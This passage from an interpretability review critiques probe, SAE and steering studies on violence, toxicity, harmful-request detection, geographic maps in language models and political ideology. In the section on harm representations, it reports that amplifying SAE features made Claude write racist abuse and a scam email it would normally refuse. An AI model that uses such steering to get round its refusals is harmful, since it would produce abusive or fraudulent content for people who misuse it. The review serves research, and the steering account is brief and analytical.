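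Current commercial models also respond differently to different religions. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) compared their responses to users considering a move from one religion to another with their responses to users considering the reverse move, and found repeatable asymmetries. Religions differ in how they receive converts and what they ask of them, so the study doesn't call these asymmetries bias. It examined advice about faith and provides no direct evidence about violence.

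*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is the study closest to the question, but it is also the least usable, because Mohammad and Sheikh state that the numerical results in their draft are placeholders. The draft also gives two different rates of violent completions for the same Llama model, 24% and 18.7%. It describes an experiment on three open models of 70 billion parameters or more. Mohammad and Sheikh applied each model's final output step to the activations at earlier layers (the logit lens) and compared the probability of violent words in prompts about Muslims with that in otherwise identical prompts about other groups. Violent words supposedly become more likely for Muslims from about layer 8 onwards, with the difference disappearing in the last few layers. This pattern would be expected if safety training suppressed the association at the output but left it intact in earlier layers.

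## Is violence one concept or several?

The 12 prompts that stood for violence in the comparison of religions all name violent people, things or acts. But a detector of "violence" might be looking for any of four things:

- violence as a topic: "Police said the bombing killed twelve people."
- a threat: "I know where you live, and you'll be sorry."
- approval of violence: "He had it coming, and I hope someone does it again."
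- a harmful request: "How do I make a bomb?"

A word list containing "bomb", "attack" and "radical" would match both the news report and the request without distinguishing them, and would miss the threat and the approval. It would also match an attack on the queen in chess and a free radical in a chemistry textbook.

Very little published work looks for violence itself inside models. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) is about violence, but it examines models' responses to short written scenarios, not their activations. Studies of internals mostly use neighbouring labels such as toxicity, hate speech, self-harm or harmful requests. These overlap only partly with the four senses. Toxicity, for example, includes insults that involve no violence but excludes a sober report of a massacre. Nobody seems to have published a probe for just threats or just approval of violence.

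### Toxic and hateful language

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested whether SAE features can detect toxic text and harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2b, Gemma-2-9b and Gemma-2-9b-IT. They added up each feature's strength over all the tokens of a text, replaced the total with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on the resulting list. Their score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that get flagged):

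F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 of 0.62. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the toxic and harmless classes. The SAE classifiers had macro F1 scores above 0.8 and often beat both a classifier based on word frequencies and a probe on the last token's activation. The comparison with the probe is a little unfair because the SAE classifiers used a sum over every token. A slur in the middle of a long comment adds to that sum but may have little effect on the last token's activation.

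The team also compared toxicity classifiers across languages. A classifier trained and tested on English could reach an F1 above 0.99. Classifiers trained on English and tested on Spanish, Russian or German had an F1 15–20% lower than those trained on the language itself. Translating the texts into English first did not beat training on the original language. Some of what the features detect therefore carries over between languages, but it is unclear from the scores whether this is hostility or just swear words that the model recognises in several languages.

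The number of features needed to detect toxicity is also unclear. In tests with different amounts of training data, the full set of features scored 0.85–0.90, compared with 0.75–0.80 for the 10 to 50 features that differed most between toxic and harmless texts. But across all the transfers between languages, the small sets had a higher average score and varied less. Gallifant and colleagues leave shifts between kinds of text, such as from news to social media, to future work.

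What such a detector finds depends heavily on the examples researchers choose. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) searched for toxicity features by running a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through an SAE. It kept the features that responded most strongly or most often, then discarded irrelevant ones by hand, which left three to eight per layer. This is a reasonable way to find features for rude words, but a politely worded threat might not activate any of them.

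*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) recorded activations at all 34 layers while a language model responded to toxic prompts, and labeled a response toxic if an existing toxicity classifier scored it 0.5 or higher. A probe trained on these labels learns to predict the classifier's labels, including its mistakes.

Hate speech raises the opposite problem to the chess example, since much of it contains no hateful word. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that current systems flag explicit hate fairly well but struggle with irony, euphemism and coded language. *HatePrototypes* (2025) looked at whether explicit and implicit hate share a representation. It summarised each class as a single vector and used these vectors to classify text across benchmarks of both kinds without further fine-tuning. It reports that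 this significantly improved transfer between models. However, those models had already been fine-tuned on hate speech or safety moderation, so the shared structure may come from that training and may not exist in an ordinary language model.

Even with a single label, results can differ a lot between datasets. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUC gap of 0.12 to 0.17 between two self-harm datasets in every model, and attributes it to label quality and the mix of texts. A direction taken from an early layer also failed in late layers. A researcher who reports "the self-harm direction" therefore has to say which layer and dataset it came from.

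### Harmful requests

The most thorough test of transfer between datasets uses requests to models. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activation at the last token of a prompt, in seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The team then tested the classifiers on prompts from three other datasets. The ranges below cover all seven models.

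| Share classified correctly | Trained with BeaverTailsEval | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training datasets | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The classifiers label most harmful prompts from an unfamiliar dataset as harmless, and using a larger model doesn't help. To see what they had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier on the words and short phrases in the prompts, without using a language model. It was usually more than 95% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Near-perfect accuracy on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm.

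GPT-4o then rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones of the same form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the original prompts flagged 63–92% of the rewritten ones as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their form, the classifiers correctly passed 83–100% of them. Single words also affected the classifiers. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, they flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts.

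Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn the form of an instruction and certain trigger words rather than harmfulness. That describes these probes fairly, but it doesn't show that the models lack a representation of harm. A probe uses whatever separates its two classes most easily, and here the classes came from datasets with different styles. Training on the bomb and bread pairs would have removed that shortcut.

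Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, had a similar problem when they looked for neurons that respond to aggression in seven languages. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their "aggressive" texts were harmful technical questions from the TechHazardQA dataset, and their other texts came from a language model. In the terms used above, they were looking for neurons that respond to harmful requests.

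For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on the aggressive texts (pₐ) and on the others (pₙ). They then computed an entropy from p = pₐ / (pₐ + pₙ):

H = −(p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p))

A neuron with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 has p = 0.75 and H = 0.56, not far below the maximum of 0.69 for a neuron with no preference. Among the neurons that preferred aggressive texts, the researchers selected those with the lowest H, then kept the ones selected in every language. H depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a neuron that is active on only one text, an aggressive one, gets the best possible score, 0.

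Requiring the neuron to qualify in all seven languages should remove many such accidents. It doesn't remove differences in subject or style between the two sets of texts, because Basu and colleagues machine-translated the English originals into the other six languages. A neuron that responds to technical questions could therefore qualify in every language.

### Is harm separate from violent words?

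Llama-3 refuses to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a question that would look much like a request for help with a crime to a model that reacted only to alarming words. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether models also represent such questions as harmful in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using chat versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

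Chat models wrap each message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's last word before the reply starts. Zhao and colleagues took activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average the exceptions resembled. These were harmless requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it accepted. At the end of the request, the exceptions mostly resembled the average for requests that matched them in harmfulness. At the end of the template, they resembled the average for requests that the model had treated the same way, by refusing or accepting them.

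So the models seem to represent the question about options as harmless and refuse it anyway. One weakness is that the refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, as did some of the accepted prompts in the harmless average. The refused prompts may be close to that average partly because prompts from one dataset resemble each other, which is the kind of shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

Zhao and colleagues also have causal evidence. They computed a harmfulness direction as the difference in means at the end of the request, and a refusal direction in the same way at the end of the template. In Llama-2, the average cosine between them was only about 0.1. They then added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. For harmless requests such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", the answer should be "No". In Qwen2,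 steering along the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the two directions do different things, although the interventions weren't quite equivalent. The team applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to all input tokens because it had little effect otherwise.

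The experiment separates harm from violent vocabulary more convincingly than it separates harm from violence as a topic. A question about a strangle in options trading, for example, uses a violent word but isn't about violence. A stricter test would compare harmless requests that are about violence, such as a student asking what caused a massacre, with harmful requests on the same subject.

### A general harm direction or many specific ones

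Researchers had already found general and narrow representations of harm in 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. There were too many features to read one by one, so the team usually began with a single prompt on a subject and looked at its most active features. These often reflected punctuation, syntax or particular words, so the team also looked for features that were active on a whole set of prompts and inactive on a contrasting set. The study of religion and violence had no such control.

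They also looked at features whose directions were close to that of a feature they already knew, and they used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's preference for one next word over another. The results included features for hatred and slurs, biological weapons and scam emails. When they used attribution to see why the model began to refuse a request for help making an illegal drug, the top feature was a general one, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse.

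Steering confirmed that some of these features can affect the output. With a feature for hatred and slurs fixed at 20 times its highest observed value, far outside anything the model computes on ordinary text, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. Turning up the scam feature could make it write a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. Templeton and colleagues caution that the racist output doesn't mean the model would say racist things in normal use, and that the existence of such features alone shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is.

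A feature can also affect toxicity without representing anything violent. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) identified features in Gemma-2-9B that it calls safety-relevant. The labels on its example features concern moral judgments, personal information, research ethics, data privacy and law. Amplifying the identified features made the output less toxic, and suppressing them made it more toxic.

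Researchers can also use probes to study whether harm is one concept. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a separate probe for each concept and compares their weights, assuming that related concepts have similar directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) did this for 55 kinds of harm, including weapons and racial hate, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10 prompts for each kind and 10 harmless prompts from Alpaca. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data but 65% on data from other sources.

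The 55 directions were nearly the same. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If they are equally long, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.95 or higher. This similarity could come from the data used to build the probes rather than from a single concept of harm in the model. Every probe compared harmful questions with the same sort of harmless instructions, so whatever separates those two datasets would be part of every direction. If that part is large, the directions will look alike, just as the shared sentence frame made the religions look alike.

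The words that most strongly activated the probes support this suspicion. For weapons, the top ten at layer 16 included "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield", "spokesman" and "the". The top ten for data theft at layer 19 contained the same words, except that "hardware" replaced "terrorism". Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe also reached high accuracy, so a single direction doesn't hold all the information that separates these prompts.

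Zhao and colleagues found more variation between categories of harm in Qwen2, using what appears to be the same set of harmful questions. The harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories, whereas the average for refusal directions was 0.89. They then steered harmful requests from this category against different harm directions and measured how often the model answered "No" when asked about harm. It answered "No" every time with the category's own direction, 32% of the time with the direction for political campaigning, and 52% of the time with an average direction over all categories.

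Those differences are hard to explain if the model has only one general direction for harm. But the direction for adult content also produced a "No" every time, so a direction can work fully on violent requests without being specific to violence. The dataset also puts hate, harassment and violence in a single category, so the experiment can't show whether the model separates violence from the other two.

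## Do models contain a map of the world?

Labels caused much of the trouble in the studies of violence, but places are easier to label. Every city has an undisputed latitude and longitude, so researchers can measure a probe's errors in kilometres.

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. Two other sets covered the United States (29,997 places) and New York City (19,838). They ran each name through three Llama-2 models and six smaller Pythia models, and saved the residual stream at the name's last token after every layer. They then fitted ridge probes to these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude.

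| R² on unseen places (linear / nonlinear probe) | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 / 0.897 | 0.799 / 0.819 | 0.219 / 0.204 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 / 0.916 | 0.825 / 0.824 | 0.237 / 0.230 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 / 0.926 | 0.864 / 0.869 | 0.359 / 0.312 |

The scores rose over roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and the Llama models did much better than the Pythia models, perhaps because they were trained on about seven times as much text. Adding a prompt that asked for the coordinates before the name made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

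The nonlinear probes had 256 neurons between the activation and the prediction, yet they gained at most 0.02 over the linear ones and did slightly worse on New York. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent location linearly. But in *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) found that nonlinear probes consistently beat linear ones on GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, which both have fewer than 2 billion parameters. Linearity may therefore depend on the model or on how researchers extract the activations.

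### What if the model has only countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection to their own result, which is that a probe could produce a map even from a model that has no representation of latitude, only a separate direction for each country.

Take a world with two countries. The first has cities at latitudes 10, 12 and 14, and the second has cities at 50, 52 and 54. The probe only needs to learn one number for each country:

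predicted latitude = 12 × (in country 1) + 52 × (in country 2)

This puts every city at the centre of its country. The squared errors sum to 16, and the squared distances from the average latitude of 32 sum to 2,416, so R² is 1 − 16/2,416 = 0.99. But the model contributed only each city's country. The probe learned the latitudes 12 and 52 from the researcher's labels, so the map is in the probe rather than the model.

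*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) predicted the location of each place in Gurnee and Tegmark's study from the average coordinates of its country, without using a language model. The R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the score for Llama-2-70B. A model that encoded only each place's country could therefore account for all of Gurnee and Tegmark's headline result.

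To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data, then used the probe to locate places in that country. They scored each prediction by proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to the target's true position than the target's own predicted position is. Guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the average error was 0.071 with the country in the training data and 0.164 without it. Leaving out US states raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out New York boroughs raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing.

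If the model had only country directions, the probe would have had no weight for the missing country and should have done much worse than 0.164. Gurnee and Tegmark still call this weak evidence. The probes put missing countries in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map but not in the right position. The model might also have features for groups of countries. For example, a probe trained on Norway and Sweden could put Denmark in about the right place if the model had a direction for Scandinavia.

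Leaving out a whole continent removes most of those neighbours as well. Barenholtz did this for two of the models, with these median errors in degrees:

| Continent left out | Places | Llama-2-7B, latitude / longitude | Pythia-2.8B, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,406 | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 |
| Americas | 9,953 | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 |
| Asia | 7,104 | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 |
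| Europe | 9,614 | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 |
| Oceania | 3,526 | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 |
| None (random split) | | 3 / 8 | 5 / 13 |

For Llama-2-7B, the R² over all five continents was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so giving every place the same average coordinates would have worked better. The test is partly unfair, because nearly all places in the Americas lie west of everything else in the data, and a linear probe can't be expected to extrapolate that far. But this doesn't explain why the probe was off by about 70 degrees on Asia. Europe and Africa lie to its west and Oceania mostly to its east, so the training data covered Asian longitudes. If the probe had found a direction that simply encoded longitude, it should have done better.

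### Positions within a country

Other results from the same study are more consistent with a map. Within countries, the Llama-2-7B probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But almost all the variation in the data is between countries, so putting Lyon south of Paris does little to improve the fit of a probe trained on the whole world.

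Barenholtz therefore removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from country membership, and fitted a new probe to what was left. Its R² for the world was about 0, as expected, but its correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53. So Llama-2-7B holds information about where places are within their countries, and country membership can't fully explain the original probe's results.

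Some of this information may come from the names. About a quarter of the place names included a state or province. Gurnee and Tegmark moved it to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so that they would not be probing the token "Iowa", but the last token can still draw on "Iowa" through attention. A stricter test would use only names without such hints.

A map should also give the distance between two places. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) tested this in models trained on descriptions of local surroundings. A linear probe could recover the coordinates of places, but it predicted the distance between two places from their activations with an R² of only 0.20. This is weak evidence against a map, because distance isn't a linear function of coordinates. For two places on a line, the distance is |x₁ − x₂|, which grows when the second place moves away in either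 direction. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ behaves like that, even if both coordinates are known exactly.

### How much of the map comes from word associations?

Barenholtz mainly wanted to know how much of the map one could get without a language model. He used static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. With three sets of vectors, the R² for coordinates was between 0.50 and 0.59. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 in his replication, close to the original result.

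Averaged word vectors can't distinguish London in England from London in Ontario, so Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. On the places it covers, the R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as for Pythia-2.8B and 0.10 to 0.11 below Llama-2-7B. This comparison favors the static vectors, because the right place has already been identified for them and they come from Wikipedia, the source of the dataset. The R² gap also understates Llama's advantage, since half of Llama's predictions were within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the static vectors.

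Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics would contain a map at all. They assume that how often two words occur together, relative to how common each word is, depends only on the distance d between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(d)

If C falls with distance, Paris and Lyon occur together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and Paris and Lima less often. Karkada and colleagues prove that a word embedding trained on such statistics arranges words in waves. For positions x on a line from −1 to 1, and a C that decays exponentially, the main components of each word's vector are

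a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …

apart from a centring and rescaling of each wave. The first wave rises across most of the line, so a linear probe can read a rough position from it, and the shorter waves add precision. In two dimensions, the places lie on a curved sheet. This would explain how a linear probe can read coordinates from a representation that isn't a flat map.

For months and years, the predicted shapes matched those in both word embeddings and the activations of a large language model. The shape for months persisted even after the team removed every sentence containing two month names, because many other words also vary with the season. The same may be true of place names, since words for climate, language and food vary by region.

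Barenholtz concludes that accurate decoding can't distinguish a model of the world from word associations. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests that the two are less opposed, because a map can arise from word associations. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as a map. Even static vectors contain a blurred map if all that's required is an arrangement that positions can be read from. But if the model must also use that arrangement to work out where things are, probes can't show whether it has a map.

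Text also seems to matter for models that process images. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) fitted coordinate probes to models trained on images with text and on images alone. For landmarks, the R² was 0.53 for MetaCLIP-base, which has 87 million parameters and was trained with text, and 0.39 for an image-only model with 1 billion parameters. Nonlinear probes did not significantly improve the result for any model. Both models used data from the same source, but the paper's table lists 12.8 billion training steps for the MetaCLIP models and 2 billion for the image-only one, which could account for part of the difference.

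### Space neurons and tests of use

To find out whether the models use location, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found what they call space neurons, which track latitude or longitude across cities, natural landmarks and buildings. The probe guided the search, but the neurons' weights came only from training the model to predict the next token.

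They then set two space neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, and looked for the places in Wikipedia text where the model's predictions worsened most. They measured this by the increase in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. For one neuron, the ten largest increases were all in descriptions of climate, mostly just before a code such as "Aw" (tropical savanna). The largest was 2.1, so the correct token became about eight times less likely. For the other neuron, five of the ten largest increases came just before the word "Europe", including one in a sentence about Mount Etna.

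These results are causal evidence that the neurons matter for some predictions about places. However, you could list the ten contexts where removal does the most harm for any neuron, and Gurnee and Tegmark don't report the average effect or compare these neurons with random ones. The first list would also fit a neuron that responds to tropical climate and tracks latitude only because climate varies with latitude.

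Their more convincing intervention was on a time neuron. Fixing its activation at different values could by itself change the decade in which the model placed a song, film or book. They also tried nine random neurons from the same layer for comparison. A similar test for a space neuron would be to change its activation and see whether the model places a European city in Asia.

Chen and colleagues came closer to that test. They gave GPT-Neo sentences that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". They took the activation at the last token of the city's name after layer 12, and changed it in small steps to reduce the error L of a coordinate probe:

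h ← h − ∂L/∂h

After 80 steps towards the true coordinates, the model's accuracy at naming the correct country rose by only 0.18 percentage points. After 80 steps in the opposite direction, it fell to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its best, so worse spatial information could lower its accuracy much more than better information could raise it. The steps away from the true location may instead have simply damaged the activation. Testing a random change of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper describes such a control only for another experiment, in which a separate classifier read the country from the last layer.

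In a more specific test with that classifier, the researchers moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the classifier's answer. General damage to the activation probably wouldn't favour South America, so this is better evidence that the direction encodes location. But the researchers trained the classifier, and its answers aren't the model's own.

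In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) tested nearness rather than coordinates. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts about 249 towns and cities in the United Kingdom. One version of each prompt used the phrase "near the city of", and the others put the town a stated distance away, from five miles to a thousand. They copied activations from the "near" prompt into the others, five layers at a time, and measured how far this shifted the model's next-word predictions towards those for "near".

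The effect was strongest in the early layers at the last word of the number, such as "hundred" in "two hundred miles". De Sabbata and colleagues think the change disrupted how the model processed the number. The effect was weaker and more spread out at "miles" and "from". The token positions in the prompts also don't match, because "near" is one token and every distance takes at least two. The results are preliminary and show more about how the model handles numbers than about whether it has a map.

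### Regional features and uneven coverage

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may be better than coordinate probes at finding the units in which a model stores geography. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) found neurons and SAE features in Mistral-7B that respond to particular regions, such as southern Italy and Wales.

Such features would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that models store location using a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place represented as a combination of the nearest ones. Cardiff, for example, might be a mixture of Europe, Britain and Wales. This would be more than a list of countries, because the features would overlap and cover progressively smaller areas, but no single direction would represent latitude. A feature for Wales doesn't establish this arrangement, because a model with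 a simple list of regions would have one too.

A map of this kind would probably be more detailed for places that appear often in the training text. The test data have a similar bias. Gurnee and Tegmark warn that the places in their dataset come from English Wikipedia and favour the English-speaking world, with far more railway stations in the United Kingdom than anywhere else. About 7% of the places that Barenholtz sorted by continent are in Africa, fewer than in Oceania. A probe could therefore be quite inaccurate across Africa without much effect on its overall score. Reporting the error for each region, on places not used to train the probe, would reveal this.

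Coverage also gets worse at smaller scales, as the low scores for New York suggest. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested newer models on locations in Los Angeles and London, using descriptions from Airbnb listings as the reference. Without further training, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3.5-9B scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings, and Gemma-4-12B scored only slightly better. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models have limited knowledge of these cities. That conclusion may be too harsh, because the scores reward similar wording and the random descriptions share the style of the reference descriptions.

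They then fine-tuned the models on listings from some areas and withheld others. Models that received coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of locations they had trained on. Models that received coordinates as a continuous vector, in which nearby locations have similar values, did better in the withheld areas. A model can therefore remember many individual places without being good at inferring what lies between them.

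### Coordinates and associations

A country's association with poverty, conflict or disease can be socially sensitive, while its coordinates are not. A model could learn either without the other, for example by placing Somalia correctly without linking it to war. In practice, though, a probe may use one to predict the other.

Barenholtz looked for words whose static vectors are more similar to place names the further north, south, east or west the places are. Eastern places were closer to British spellings, such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". Southern places were closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue". Similarity to some of these words had correlations of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude. A latitude probe could therefore rely partly on an association with tropical disease, and steering along its direction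 might change what a model writes about health as well as location.

A city's name can suggest its demographics or economic growth as well as its location. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by collecting activations for their probes from prompts that asked for the city's latitude and longitude. Such a prompt may make the coordinates more prominent in the activations, but it doesn't remove the other information.

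Comparing neighbouring countries would be a better way to separate associations from location. Haiti and the Dominican Republic share an island, so their coordinates are very similar, but Haiti is much poorer. If a direction separates rich from poor in many such pairs, including pairs the researcher didn't use to find it, it is unlikely to represent location. The researcher would still have to check that it reflects poverty and not language or colonial history.

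The 2025 study of Mistral-7B leaves social and economic associations as an open question, and Simbeck and Mahran's regional keyword counts concern religions, not poverty or conflict. Gamboa and colleagues' work on biased answers is more relevant, because the neurons they identified for nationality bias were among those that overlapped most with the neurons for other kinds of bias. A harmful association with a country may therefore depend partly on components unrelated to geography, so a search limited to space neurons or regional features could miss it.

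## Do models place politicians on a left–right scale?

Political scientists' standard left–right scale for members of the US Congress is DW-NOMINATE, which scores them from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) using only their votes. These scores are estimates, and are more open to dispute than a city's coordinates. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, searched three open models for these scores, much as Gurnee and Tegmark had searched for latitude. Kim et al.'s probes put lawmakers in nearly the right order, and the paper concludes that language models have a linear representation of American political ideology. However, almost every member of Congress is a Democrat or a Republican, so a probe that detected only each member's party would also get the order nearly right.

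### A scale made from votes

DW-NOMINATE assumes that lawmakers who usually vote together hold similar positions. It places each lawmaker at a point in a two-dimensional space and adjusts the points to fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. In *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a student paper from Brown University, Nourji (2026) describes the first dimension as the standard liberal–conservative axis and the second as divisions that have changed over time, such as regional or racial ones. The probing studies use only the first dimension. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional votes.

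One dimension can fit the votes this well even if political views vary along several. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) summarises a finding by Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) that when parties are strongly polarised, votes line up along the party split even if lawmakers differ on several underlying issues.

The scores also treat a vote against one's own party as a sign of moderation, whatever the reason for it. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* that DW-NOMINATE places Bernie Sanders nearer the centre because he sometimes votes against the Democrats from the left. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) calls this the "AOC problem", after Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, because the scores put known progressives in the moderate wing of their party. If a model represents Ocasio-Cortez as far to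 the left, a comparison with DW-NOMINATE will count that as an error, although most people would place her there too.

### One probe for every attention head

Kim and colleagues used all 552 people with a score for the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including replacements, non-voting delegates and the president. For each person, they gave the model a prompt that asked for a statement by that person, "a politician in the United States", without mentioning a party. The prompt also began the reply with "In 2019", the name again, and "said that". They recorded activations at the end of this prompt, before the model generated any text.

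They probed each of Llama-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32 heads) separately, using the 128 numbers that each head outputs. For each head, they split the lawmakers at random into two groups of 276, fitted a ridge probe to one group, and used it to predict the scores of the other. Then they swapped the groups and averaged the two Spearman correlations.

| Spearman correlation | Llama-2-7b-chat | Mistral-7b-instruct | Vicuna-7b |
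|---|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best single head, nonlinear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Average prediction of the best 32 heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Average prediction of the best 512 heads | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Probes trained on shuffled scores | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |

Many or most of the heads between about layer 10 and layer 20 reached around 0.8, so Kim and colleagues locate the information mainly in the middle layers. This fits Llama-2, whose best head is in layer 15, better than Vicuna, whose two best heads are in layers 24 and 22. The average prediction of 512 heads, half of those in the model, is almost as accurate as the best head's prediction. The information is therefore available in many heads, and it would be wrong to call any one of them an ideology head.

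### What would a party label score?

Suppose Congress had 276 Democrats, ranked 1 to 276 from left to right, and 276 Republicans, ranked 277 to 552. The real parties weren't exactly equal in size, but the lack of overlap is realistic, at least for the Senate. Wu and colleagues note that no Democratic senator in the 116th Congress had a DW-NOMINATE score to the right of any Republican's.

Spearman correlation is the covariance of the true and predicted ranks, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The variance of the ranks 1 to 552 is (552² − 1)/12, or about 25,392. The average rank is 138.5 for Democrats and 414.5 for Republicans, each 138 away from the overall average of 276.5.

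Now take a probe that gets every party right but orders the members at random within each party. Only the gap between the parties contributes to the covariance, which is 138² = 19,044. Both sets of ranks have a variance of 25,392, so

ρ = 19,044 / 25,392 = 0.75

If the probe instead outputs just two values, one per party, all members of a party tie and share its average rank. The covariance is still 19,044, but the variance of the predicted ranks falls to 19,044 as well:

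ρ = 19,044 / √(25,392 × 19,044) = 0.87

Both probes capture exactly the same information, and the second scores higher only because it doesn't add a random order to that information. If the parties were split 55 to 45, the scores would be 0.74 and 0.86, so assuming parties of equal size makes little difference.

The best head in Llama-2 reaches a correlation of 0.854, slightly lower than party labels alone would give. Averaging 32 heads brings the three models to about the same level as the party labels. A high correlation on this test is therefore not evidence that a model's political scale has more than two positions.

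It would be unfair to stop there, because a ridge probe outputs a continuous number and almost never produces ties. The right comparison for it is 0.75, and 0.854 is clearly higher. Choosing the luckiest of 1,024 heads might add something like 0.03, which isn't enough to close the gap. If the probe never mixes up the parties, and r is its average rank correlation within a party, then

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

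A score of 0.854 gives an r of about 0.42, and the highest score in the table, 0.885, gives 0.54. If the probe sometimes places a member among the other party, r would have to be higher to produce the same score. So the activations probably contain some information about who is more conservative within each party, though much less than most readers would expect from a score of 0.85.

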